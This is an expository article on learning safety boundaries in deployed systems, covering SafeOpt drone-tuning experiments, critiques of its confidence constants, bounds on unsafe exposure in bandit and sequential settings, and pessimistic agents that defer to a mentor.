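# Learning safety limits by approaching them in live use

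## What it means to learn a safety limit in use

Learning a safety limit in use means putting a system to work before anyone knows exactly where its safe behaviour ends, then adjusting the limit based on what happens. The evidence comes from close calls, minor failures and moments when a person had to step in. Engineers do this with robots, self-driving cars and software services, and most people have done it themselves. For example, someone who buys a bicycle with stronger brakes does not know how hard they can pull the front lever, so they brake gently for a week. Then a car door opens in front of them, they pull hard, and the rear wheel briefly leaves the road. The next morning they try firmer stops in an empty car park, and after that they know roughly how hard they can safely pull.

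Instead of the rider learning the limit in use, the manufacturer could have printed a cautious maximum in the manual, or the rider could have asked an experienced cyclist or read test results for that model. To be worthwhile, learning in use has to improve on both fixed limits and second-hand evidence.

### Terms

- Safety boundary: the line between the states, actions or settings that are acceptably safe and those that are not. For the rider it is a certain pull on the lever, at a given speed and on a given surface.
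- Crossing: an event in which the system goes past the safety boundary, whether or not anyone comes to harm.
- Near-miss: an event that came close to causing harm, or could have caused it, but did not.
- Intervention: a person or a separate safeguard blocks, corrects or takes over from the system. When a person assumes control, it is a takeover.
- Exposure: the number of crossings that occur before the system has learned the boundary and respects it. Under simple assumptions a short formula gives its expected value.
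- Safe starting set: the settings or behaviours that the operator knows to be safe before learning begins, such as gentle braking on a dry road.
- Conservative prior: a cautious assumption about where the boundary lies, which the operator adopts before there is evidence from use.

Crossings and near-misses are counted separately, though some events, like the lifted wheel, are both. A robot that speeds through an empty warehouse aisle crosses its boundary, but the crossing may not appear in any incident log. A careful driver can have a near-miss without crossing any boundary if someone else almost hits them.

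The boundary also lies earlier than the harm. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, start from a set of failure states that a machine must never enter, and point out that the boundary must also exclude states from which no later action can prevent failure. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, give the example of a robot that is still inside its permitted area but moving too fast to stop before the edge. A robot that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second and 4 metres to stop from 4 metres per second, so its boundary depends on both position and speed.

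A learner that expands outward from what it knows combines a safe starting set with a conservative prior. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes this for a machine that assigns each state a danger value and must stay below a threshold. Because the true value is uncertain, the learner keeps an upper and a lower estimate. On the pessimistic reading, a state counts as safe only if its upper estimate is below the threshold. The lower estimate helps show whether a doubtful state is still worth investigating. To judge states it has never visited, the learner assumes a maximum rate at which danger can rise from one state to the next. Suppose the threshold is 10, the upper estimate at the current speed is 4, and danger is assumed to rise by at most 2 for each extra unit of speed. Then speeds less than 3 units higher count as safe, and measurements there can justify the next step. If danger actually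 rises by 4 per unit, a step that counted as safe can take the machine well over the threshold.

### Why a limit set in advance is too tight or wrong somewhere

A manual that gives one maximum pull for the brake lever has to cover dry tarmac, wet leaves, a steep hill and a heavy rucksack. A figure chosen for the worst of these is far too cautious on an ordinary day, but raising it to suit an ordinary day makes it too high in the rain. More detailed rules reduce the problem only for the conditions their author thought of.

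In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) observes that people who write work instructions cannot foresee all the local circumstances, and that they often write a rule for one task when the worker is doing several. In practice, hardly anyone follows such rules to the letter, and civil servants who want to stop an office from working can do so by following them exactly.

Engineers can try to calculate the boundary of a machine's safe region. According to Massiani and colleagues, this requires an accurate model of the machine and a great deal of computing power, so engineers usually settle for a cautious approximation that lies inside the true safe region. Often they have no accurate model to start from. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) allows for cases in which the cost function, the robot's behaviour and the safety constraints may all be unknown at first.

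David Collingridge formulated a broader version of this difficulty, which philosophers of technology call the control dilemma. A technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody knows its effects yet. By the time the effects are clear, society depends on the technology and changing it is hard. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) describes two responses. One is to anticipate the effects better, and the other is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and adjust. *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a collection of papers on technology as experiment, reports a similar distinction by Viola Schiaffonati between control through anticipation and control that people exercise once the product is in society. Prior testing still matters under both responses. Van de Poel's first condition for a responsible experiment is that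 no other reasonable way of gaining the knowledge remains, so laboratory and field tests come first.

A safety limit need not be accurate everywhere. Massiani and colleagues prove this for a machine with a given controller, the part that chooses its actions. The limit must permit the safe action closest to the one the controller would take without it, and must rule out any unsafe action that is as close or closer. They call those unsafe actions the critical set. Errors elsewhere make no difference, because the controller would never choose those actions. For example, a cyclist who never exceeds 20 kilometres per hour does not need to know the exact braking limit at 50. This favours learning in use, since ordinary operation takes the machine to the situations where accuracy matters. However, a learner that begins with too generous a limit may discover the unsafe actions in the critical set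 by taking them.

### Why uneventful operation says little about the boundary

The rider's week of gentle braking showed that gentle braking was safe, but it gave almost no information about how hard a pull would lift the wheel. Records of normal operation have the same weakness, which can be easy to miss when the records are long.

A clean record is weaker evidence about the failure rate than it looks. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, roughly 3/*n*. Gao and colleagues calculate that this rate is 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. Getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the same conditions as later use, so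 3,000 gentle stops don't show how likely a hard stop is to fail.

So a learner has to go nearer the boundary to find it. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that score well. To improve, it must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which researchers call exploration.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that nearly all the theory behind such methods assumes the learner can recover from any mistake. The theory may assume that losses are limited, that the environment resets after each attempt, or that the learner can always return to an earlier state. None of these assumptions holds for a fatal crash, which no amount of careful driving afterwards can offset. But a learner that avoids an action gets no information about what that action would have done.

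Liaw and Plaut illustrate the problem with a "Heaven or Hell problem", in which a learner faces two actions, one with unlimited benefit and one with unlimited harm. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so the learner can only guess. Every method of safe learning avoids this by also assuming that the designer already knows the constraint, that a safe fallback action exists, that a competent person is there to ask, or that similar situations have similar outcomes. Liaw and Plaut combine a fallback (doing nothing) with the assumption about similar situations, and they prove that a cautious learner may still do nothing indefinitely. If every situation is far from anything familiar, acting might be harmless or ruinous, and the learner could find out which only by acting. How much a system can learn safely therefore depends heavily on how much its operator can truthfully assume at the outset.

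### The learning loop

Learning in use has five steps, and it can fail at any of them.

1. Operate. The system works inside its current limit, which may come from a safe starting set, a conservative prior or the designers' best guess.
2. Detect a close call. A sensor, a person or an outside complaint shows that the system came near the boundary or went past it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* makes close monitoring a condition of treating a new technology as an experiment at all, since without it nobody learns anything about the effects.
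3. Diagnose it. Similar events can have different causes. When a robot's gripper closes on air, Gao and colleagues note, its estimate of the object's position may be out of date, the grasp may be unsuitable, or the movement may come too late. Diagnosis also has to settle whether the limit was wrong or whether the system broke a limit that was right. Tightening the limit does little for the second problem.
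4. Change the limit. Engineers can retrain the part of the system that chooses actions, or they can adjust a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it predicts failure. They can also leave the software alone and restrict where and when it runs.
5. Check the change. The new version needs a test of the situation that caused trouble and of the things it used to do well. A quiet month is weak evidence, for the reason given by the 3/*n* rule. Rasmussen adds a complication from industry, where people often adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it.

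The loop then starts again from the corrected limit. The rider did all five steps alone in about a day. In a company, the operator, the person who notices a problem, the engineer who diagnoses it and the manager who approves the change may work in different departments, and the system may keep running while they confer.

### Deliberate search and accidental discovery

The rider in the car park was carrying out a deliberate search, in which the operator plans to approach the limit. The rider chose the place, began with moderate stops and could give up at any point. The car door was an accidental discovery, in which a system already in service turns out to have crossed the limit, as when Waymo's driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses.

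van de Poel makes a related distinction for technology in general. Any new technology amounts to a de facto experiment on society, because some consequences will surprise people however carefully they try to foresee them. Its operators can turn this into a deliberate experiment if they monitor it, scale it up in conscious steps and stand ready to stop.

An organisation that discovers a safety limit by accident may have approached it in quite a regular way. Rasmussen argues that organisations drift towards the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance" because managers press for efficiency while workers look for easier ways to do the job. Everyday variations in how people work act as small experiments, and those two pressures favour the ones that save money or effort. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people dealing separately with cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and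 harbour design had made the decisions that set the conditions for the accident. None of them could see the whole picture, and nobody had planned to test the ship's stability.

A company that expands a service in planned steps may run into a danger it had not considered. That is still an accidental discovery, because the company had not identified that limit and set out to approach it. The difference affects what anyone can know about exposure. In a deliberate search, someone keeps count from a known start date. After an accidental discovery, investigators have to reconstruct how many crossings came before the first one anyone noticed, and the records may not allow it.

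### What to compare across cases

The first feature is whether a crossing can be undone. A service that slows down for a minute recovers, but a person injured by a robot may not. *The Role of Error in Organizing Behaviour* makes reversibility the basis of safety, arguing that people who have to adapt will make errors, so reliability depends on their being able to recover after they cross a boundary. A few crossings may be acceptable for the sake of an accurate limit when recovery is possible, but even one may be too many when it is not.

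Fast detection matters because an alarm helps only if it leaves time to act, and because an unnoticed fault keeps causing the system to cross the safety limit. The number of crossings grows with the number of copies in service, since a thousand vehicles running the same software can repeat the same mistake on the same day.

People can bear a risk without having agreed to it. The cyclist bore most of the risk and chose to take it. A passenger in a driverless taxi has at least chosen to get in, but the pedestrian at the crossing has not agreed to any risk from the taxi. Asking everyone is rarely practical, and van de Poel gives two further reasons why the medical rule of informed consent works badly for technology. It would give each affected person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else, and the information that a reasonable person would want may not exist yet. Van de Poel instead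 proposes that the people affected receive information, have some influence over the experiment and can withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approves it. The proposal also requires hazards and benefits to be distributed fairly, with extra protection for vulnerable people.

The last feature is whether updating the system moves the boundary. Boundaries can also move without an update. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) studies mobile phone network settings whose safe region changes shape while the network runs, so that the learner can guarantee safety in only a smaller part of it. An update adds a change that the operator makes. New software may brake later or choose different routes, and then a part of the boundary that the old version never approached becomes important, and the old version's clean record does not cover that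 part.

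## Tuning a flying robot outward from settings known to be safe

A quadrotor is a drone with four propellers. Its controller is the software that tilts the drone to correct errors in its position. The controller has a few numerical settings, such as how hard to correct an error and how strongly to damp the correction. With conservative settings the drone reaches its target late, while with aggressive ones it overshoots, oscillates and may crash. Engineers can roughly estimate good settings from a mathematical model of the drone, but they usually then adjust them by hand between flights.

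The SafeOpt algorithm starts from at least one setting known to be safe and tests settings further out only after certifying them as safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with two applications. One was film recommendation, where an unsafe choice was a film the user would strongly dislike, and the other was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where an unsafe choice was a stimulus that hurt the patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applied SafeOpt to a drone, and *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to handle several safety limits at once.

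### A prediction and an uncertainty for every setting

When each trial requires a flight, engineers often use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. The method needs few trials, but the settings that would improve the model most tend to lie far from the starting point. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that, as a result, the method often tries unstable controllers early on.

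SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process to restrict the choice of settings. For every setting, including untried ones, this model gives a predicted result, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which expresses how far off the prediction may be. σ is small near a setting with a measured result and grows with distance. How fast it grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the results at two settings should be.

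Safety depends on the margin, the amount by which a measured quantity stays inside its limit. If the drone may rotate at up to 0.5 radians per second and peaks at 0.4 during a flight, the margin is 0.1. The algorithm puts a confidence interval around each predicted margin, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where μ is the predicted margin, σ is its standard deviation and β sets the interval's width. If μ is 1, σ is 0.2 and β is 2, the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.4.

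### How the search proceeds

Each round has four steps.

1. Certify. The algorithm takes the lower end of the interval at a setting it already counts as safe, and subtracts the largest fall in the margin that could occur on the way to a new setting. If the result is still zero or more, the new setting joins the safe set. In symbols, the condition is ℓ − L × d ≥ 0, where ℓ is the lower end, d is the distance and L is the steepest slope the engineer considers possible. If there are several safety limits, the new setting has to pass for each.
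2. Shortlist. Some safe settings are "expanders", which means that a good result there would certify at least one new setting. Others are "maximisers", which might turn out to perform best. A setting is a maximiser if the upper end of its performance interval is at least as high as the best lower end in the safe set. The algorithm ignores safe settings that are neither.
3. Test. From the shortlist it picks the setting with the widest interval, and the drone flies with it.
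4. Update. The new measurement narrows the intervals nearby, and the next round begins.

The search can stop when the widest interval on the shortlist is narrower than an accuracy ε that the operator chose in advance, because further tests would then change little. The algorithm then returns the safe setting whose performance interval has the highest lower end.

Early in a search, almost all tests are on the edge of the safe set, because the model is least certain there. Later, the algorithm alternates between expanding the set and comparing the best candidates.

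### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues prove two things about SafeOpt, and Berkenkamp and colleagues extend the proof to several limits. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the operator chooses δ, every setting that the algorithm tests during the whole run is safe. With the same probability, after a finite number of tests the algorithm's recommendation performs within ε of the best setting that it could safely have reached. The proof depends on these assumptions:

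- The safe starting set contains at least one setting, and everything in it really is safe.
- The list of possible settings is finite, so a continuous range has to become a grid.
- Neither performance nor any safety margin changes faster than L per unit of distance, and the engineer knows L.
- The unknown functions belong to the family that the kernel describes, and their norm is at most a known number B. The norm is a single number that expresses how large and how irregular a function is by the kernel's standard.
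- The measurement noise has a known bound, or at least extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known spread.
- The width factor β comes from a formula that contains B, δ and the noise level.
- The functions stay the same throughout the search. A worn propeller would break this assumption.

The failure probability δ covers only bad luck with noisy measurements. It does not include the chance that one of the assumptions is false.

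Berkenkamp and colleagues also consider changing conditions that the algorithm does not control, such as the battery level or the drone's required speed. The safety guarantee then holds only if the algorithm has at least one setting known to be safe under each new condition. If it has none, it has to stop and ask an expert.

### What happens when the assumed slope is wrong

Suppose a tested setting has a safety margin of at least 0.6, and the engineer assumes that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit. Moving 0.3 units can then reduce the margin by at most 0.6, so the algorithm certifies every setting within 0.3 units. But if the margin can actually change by 4 per unit, the same move can reduce it by 1.2, to −0.6. Any certified setting more than 0.15 units away may therefore be unsafe.

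This problem is worse because the algorithm selects uncertain settings, which tend to be near the edge of the certified range. Its first test may therefore exceed the actual safety limit, without a smaller step beforehand that would have exposed the error.

Assuming too steep a slope is safe but restricts the search. If the engineer assumes 8 per unit, the certified range shrinks to 0.075, so on a grid with settings 0.1 apart, the search would never leave its starting point.

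### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues flew a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 under an overhead camera system. The drone's on-board controller was proprietary, so they had no accurate model of how it would respond. A laptop chose each new setting in less than a second, and the flights continued without human help.

Their version of the algorithm departed from the theory in two ways. First, they dropped the slope L because they found it hard to specify. Instead, they certified a setting whenever the model's lower bound was above the limit. They prove that this keeps the safety guarantee, but it makes it difficult to prove that the search covers everything it could safely reach. Second, they fixed the width factor at 2, since the theoretical value can be too cautious for experiments. By their account, a constant width roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial, rather than over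 the whole run. If each trial independently had a 1% chance of failure, a run of 30 would have a 26% chance of at least one failure.

In the first experiment, the drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm tuned two settings of a simple controller. The starting controller was stable but performed poorly. The researchers deliberately included settings among the options that were certain to cause a crash, and they set the safety limit so that no tested controller should perform significantly worse than the first. None of the 30 flights fell below the limit, and the final controller made the move quickly and smoothly. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 flights without a failure are, alone, still compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. The flights were also not independent, because the algorithm used earlier results to choose each one.

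The second experiment used a more elaborate controller, with one setting for how quickly the drone reacts and another for damping. The researchers again defined safety by performance alone, which they now measured by position error. Faster reactions reduce position error, so the search moved towards very aggressive settings. Those settings also amplify noise in the measurements, and the drone had a serious crash that ended the run. The search was meant to find the edge of acceptable performance, but the result led the researchers to conclude that a limit on performance could not properly express what was safe.

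They corrected this by adding a second limit, which capped the drone's rotation at 0.5 radians per second, because a drone that oscillates rotates quickly. The search then stopped before crossing this limit, and its improvement came mostly from increasing the damping. The limit left little room, because the drone can hardly make the one-metre move with a peak rotation below 0.4 radians per second.

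The correction also held on a different task. The drone flew circles with a radius of one metre, starting at 1 metre per second, under the same cap on rotation and a maximum average position error of 0.2 metres. The researchers then raised the speed in steps, each time choosing the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one setting as safe. Data from slow flights helped to certify settings for faster ones. They reached 1.8 metres per second without crossing a safety limit, and beyond that the position error would have exceeded its maximum. The best settings were gentler at that speed, because the aggressive ones that worked well at low speed were unsafe at high speed.

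All of this relied on the researchers' judgement about the kernel. For the simple controller, they assumed that changing a setting by 0.05 to 0.1 could change performance greatly, and they kept such values fixed throughout. Adjusting the kernel to the incoming data can give intervals that miss the true function, because the algorithm itself selects the data.

### The constants that nobody knows

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) make the main objection to SafeOpt in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. SafeOpt's theorem is correct, but every implementation they know of replaces the theoretical width factor with a convenient constant, so the guarantee no longer applies.

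Engineers do this because the original formula gives very wide intervals. Sui and colleagues set the square of the width factor to 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of the current trial and γ measures how much the trials can reveal about the function. Even if B and γ are both 1, the width factor is about 211 at the tenth trial with δ at 5%. An interval of 211 standard deviations on either side would certify almost nothing, whereas the drone experiments used 2.

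To find out whether the shortcut matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions that satisfied the theory's assumptions and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With a width factor of 2, the true function left its interval somewhere in 27% of cases on average, and some functions did far worse than others. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with three ways of choosing the width:

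| Width factor | Runs with at least one crossing, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed from the true norm | 0 |
| Computed from a norm that was too low | 1,338 |

In the last two rows, the operator had asked for a failure probability of at most 1%, or about 100 failed runs. With a norm that was too low, more than 13 times as many runs failed. These figures come from a single simulated function, so they don't estimate how often real robots would fail. But they show that a conventional setting can push failures above the requested limit even when the kernel is exactly right, which it rarely is in practice.

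Fiedler and colleagues argue that using the correct norm isn't a practical fix, because nobody can supply it. Mathematicians can describe the norm in many ways, but none of them turns what an engineer knows about a machine into a number. If engineers choose a very large value for safety, the search can get stuck at the start, and nobody can tell which values count as very large. Engineers can't adjust the constants by trial and error either, because SafeOpt is for situations in which every test has to be safe, including the first. Estimating the slope L beforehand has the same difficulty, since the estimate requires measurements at settings that must already be safe.

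A later paper from the same group, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice if they depend on a bound for the norm. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) had already noted that this bound, B, is hard to set, and that an algorithm with any fixed value of B therefore has no formal safety guarantee.

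Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) cover 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation in their review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They report that most practical applications of the safe variant still fix the width factor at a value such as 2 or 3. They accept that this may produce usefully cautious behaviour, but they also cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and colleagues in which badly chosen model settings led to safety violations.

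With a fixed width, SafeOpt explores carefully, but its safety depends on how well the engineer has guessed. That may be enough for a laboratory drone that can be repaired after a crash, but it is a weak basis for choosing a patient's treatment, one of the uses Sui and colleagues had in mind.

### Repairs and recent uses

Safe learning always needs some assumption about the unknown system, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. The repairs therefore replace the norm bound with something that engineers may find easier to judge or estimate.

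Fiedler and colleagues propose two algorithms. Real-β-SafeOpt uses a newer, much tighter formula for the width factor. It produced the clean result in the table, but it still needs the norm. LoSBO removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It takes the measured margin and subtracts the largest possible measurement error, then L times the distance. If the drone's measured margin is 0.7 and the error is at most 0.1, the true margin is at least 0.6, and LoSBO subtracts L times the distance from 0.6, as in the slope example.

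If L and the error bound are correct, LoSBO is certain to be safe, while SafeOpt is safe only with high probability. LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe setting to test next, so a poor model slows the search but does not make it unsafe. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well, although it did in simulation. Its safety also depends on L, so the example with a true slope of 4 applies in full. An engineer can at least interpret a slope as the machine's sensitivity to a setting. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, but say this is not trivial. They also report that Menn and colleagues used LoSBO in 2024 to tune the steering control of a car.

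Other repairs keep the norm and estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this while the search is running. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) goes further and proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. The algorithm has to overestimate because a function fitted to the data has a lower norm than the true function. Researchers are still working on the estimate itself, for instance in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

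Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that such estimates, when they come with statistical guarantees, hold on average over a population of functions and not for the worst case. Their own method has the same limit but does not need the norm. A computer generates hundreds or thousands of random functions that fit the measurements so far, and the lowest and highest of them at each setting form the interval. A setting counts as safe if even the lowest function stays within the limit there. In one example the standard theory required 21,338 random functions, and a refined version required 674.

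They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to balance upright. The algorithm started from a single safe pair of settings and ran 20 trials, in which the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its centre position and the rod within 45 degrees of vertical. No trial crossed either limit, and the rod swayed much less by the end. The guarantee allowed a 10% chance of an unsafe setting in each trial, so two crossings in 20 trials would not have been surprising. It also holds only if the true function resembles the randomly generated ones, and the researchers leave the effect of a mismatch to future work.

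Mobile phone networks are another recent application. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tunes network settings under limits such as the share of users with adequate signal quality. The safety bound in *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* still contains a known norm bound B and the factor of 300 from the 2015 formula. Fiedler and colleagues point to a 2021 study that used this type of algorithm to adjust deep brain stimulation. Stenger and colleagues list applications to walking robots and rotating drives, as well as a 2024 experiment in which Holzapfel and colleagues retuned a quadcopter when its behaviour changed. The quadcopter experiment addresses the assumption that the functions stay fixed, which matters for any machine that remains in service after the search.

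### Safe regions on the far side of an unsafe one

SafeOpt can miss the best safe setting even when every assumption is correct. Suppose a drone flies well with gentle settings and with very stiff ones, but oscillates dangerously with anything in between. A search that starts at the gentle end never finds the stiff settings.

The certification rule prevents the search from crossing unsafe settings. If a safe setting is 0.2 units from an unsafe one and the steepest slope is 2, the margin at the safe setting must be less than 0.4, because it falls below zero within that distance. Dividing the margin by the slope gives a certified range of less than 0.2, which ends before the unsafe setting. This is true of every safe setting, and the steps become shorter as the search approaches the boundary. The search can't get past the unsafe settings if it tunes only one parameter, but with two or more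 it may find a way around if a connected safe route exists.

Sui and colleagues account for this limit in their guarantee by comparing the final result with the best setting the search could reach from where it started. Berkenkamp and colleagues observe that the version without a slope has a similar restriction in practice, because with typical kernels it can certify only settings close to those already tested.

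An engineer who already knows a safe setting in the second region can add it to the safe starting set. Otherwise, *GoSafe* (2021) lets a robot try a setting that the algorithm has not certified, while a monitor tracks the robot's position and speed. The monitor switches to a proven backup controller before the robot leaves the states from which that controller can still keep it safe. If the monitor never has to switch, the algorithm has found a new safe region without crossing the settings in between. The method requires enough time to react, which a drone that begins to drift may allow, but a painful stimulus hurts the patient before anyone can change the setting.

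## How many unsafe events a learner must go through

SafeOpt is designed never to test an unsafe setting, but it needs a setting known to be safe and an assumption about how quickly danger can increase as the setting changes. A learner that has neither can find out that a setting is unsafe only by trying it. It will therefore cross the safety boundary, but under some conditions the number of crossings has a provable limit.

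### Discarding unsafe options

A warehouse robot might be able to pick up boxes with many different grips. Each grip drops a fixed but unknown share of boxes, and trying one grip reveals nothing about the others. Statisticians call this kind of repeated choice a multi-armed bandit problem. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) studies how a learner can weed out the unsafe options in such a problem.

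If no dropped box is acceptable, the learner discards a grip the first time it drops one, and so never discards a perfect grip. A grip that drops one box in 20 lasts 20 tries on average, and one that drops one in 1,000 lasts 1,000 tries. Exposure is the total number of tries of unsafe grips, including tries in which no box is dropped, so its expected value is the sum of these averages over all the unsafe grips.

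Most applications tolerate a few failures, and then one dropped box proves little. For this case Castellano and colleagues adapted Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which updates a score after every result. The operator chooses a required safety level, a gap above it and an error tolerance α. With a required safety of 0.9, a gap of 0.05 and α at 0.1, the test compares two hypotheses about each option, that it is safe 90% of the time or 95% of the time:

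1. Each option starts with a score of 1.
2. An unsafe result is twice as likely under the 90% hypothesis (10% against 5%), so it doubles the score.
3. A safe result is slightly less likely under that hypothesis, so it multiplies the score by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947.
4. When the score reaches 1/α, here 10, the learner discards the option.

Four unsafe results in a row are enough to discard a new option, and about 13 safe results cancel out one unsafe result. Unlike Wald's original test, this version never ends by classifying an option as safe, so it keeps monitoring every option still in use.

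Castellano and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the test eventually discards every unsafe option. It has at most a 10% chance of ever discarding an option that is safe at least 95% of the time. They also show that the average number of tries before the test discards an unsafe option is at most 1 + ln(1/α)/D, where α is the 10% above and D is the average rise per try in the logarithm of the score for an option exactly at the required level. Here D is about 0.0207, so the limit is about 112 tries.

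That figure is too low because the proof treats the last result as an average one. The test can stop only on an unsafe result, which doubles the score, so the corrected limit is (ln(1/α) + ln 2)/D, or about 145 tries. This is still finite, so the main conclusion holds. The test also rules out worse options sooner, with a corrected limit of about 31 tries for an option that is safe 80% of the time.

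Castellano and colleagues simulated these settings on 1,000 options, with several values of α. They drew each option's true safety uniformly between 0.8 and 1, so about half were unsafe, and averaged the results over 16 runs. Exposure rose until the learner had discarded every unsafe option, then stayed flat. With about 500 unsafe options and α at 0.1, the corrected limit allows roughly 72,500 tries of unsafe options in total. The learner discarded most of them sooner than the limit, but a few lasted longer because the limit applies only to the average.

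A larger gap or a larger α reduced exposure but made the test discard more safe options. Some of these losses are inherent in the test's design. For example, an option that is safe 92% of the time meets the 90% requirement, but its unsafe results raise the score faster than its safe results lower it, so the test will eventually discard it.

Finding the safe options is easier than finding the best one. A learner searching for the best option has to keep trying inferior ones, and the number of those tries grows without limit.

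### When the damage comes later

Some mistakes, unlike a dropped box, take time to show. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to sequences of decisions, where each action affects the next situation. It defines an action as unsafe if it leaves some chance of damage whatever the learner does afterwards, as with the robot that is moving too fast to stop before an edge.

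The learner keeps a table of every action in every situation and initially treats them all as safe. When an action causes damage, the learner marks it as unsafe. It also marks any action that leads to a situation where every available action is already marked, so the marks spread backwards from the damage one step at a time.

Suppose a robot can enter a one-way ramp with five positions and a drop at the end. After the first fall, it marks only the move from the fifth position as unsafe. On the next visit, it marks the move from the fourth, because that move leads to a position with no safe way out. The robot falls six times before it marks the entrance. If entering the ramp caused damage immediately, the robot would mark the entrance after entering once.

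The expected number of unsafe events in this setting is at most (L + 1) × (N/ρ) × ln(N + 1). N is the number of combinations of situation and action, and ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of moving from one situation to another. L is the lag, the largest number of steps that may pass before damage from an unsafe action can appear. With 400 combinations and ρ at 0.1, the limit is about 48,000 for a lag of 1 and about 240,000 for a lag of 9. Castellano and colleagues accept that the bound is loose, so the fivefold increase is more informative than the totals.

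They tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The robot first made two million practice runs with random moves, each ending at a collision or after 100 steps. It then learned to reach a target while avoiding the moves it had marked. It succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner succeeded in only 49, both after 20,000 training runs and after 50,000. This comparison doesn't count the practice runs, which would be impractical with a real robot that breaks when it hits a wall.

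*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, an algorithm breaks its safety limit only during an initial estimation phase. The total violation is therefore at most the length of that phase multiplied by the largest violation possible in one round.

### When a single crossing is irreversible

Limiting crossings to a finite number is not enough if one of them can kill someone. Even in the strictest version of the grip test, each unsafe option must fail once.

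Thorough exploration is especially dangerous here. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, will either happen or become permanently out of reach. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because in the real world this would mean losing most of its other abilities too. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot obtain almost the maximum reward forever, since it could then stop exploring.

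The usual definition of success compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal.

One response is to stay close to familiar situations. Liaw and Plaut show that a learner which always acts on its first turn, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations. It divides the situations in that region into small groups and stops acting in any group where acting has proved harmful. It still makes mistakes, but the size of the region limits how bad they can be. This approach relies on knowing how quickly outcomes can worsen as situations become less familiar, much as SafeOpt relies on its assumed slope.

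The other response is to get the information from someone who already has it.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst and sometimes hands over to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy that the designers trust. The agent holds many models of the world and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives. It plans with the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest score. It hands over if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan scores zero.

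In the long run, this agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of handing over falls towards zero. The main safety theorem is that as β approaches 100%, so does the probability that the agent never causes an event that hasn't happened before. Designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the second model keeps the same probability relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero reward. The agent then chooses another plan or hands over control.

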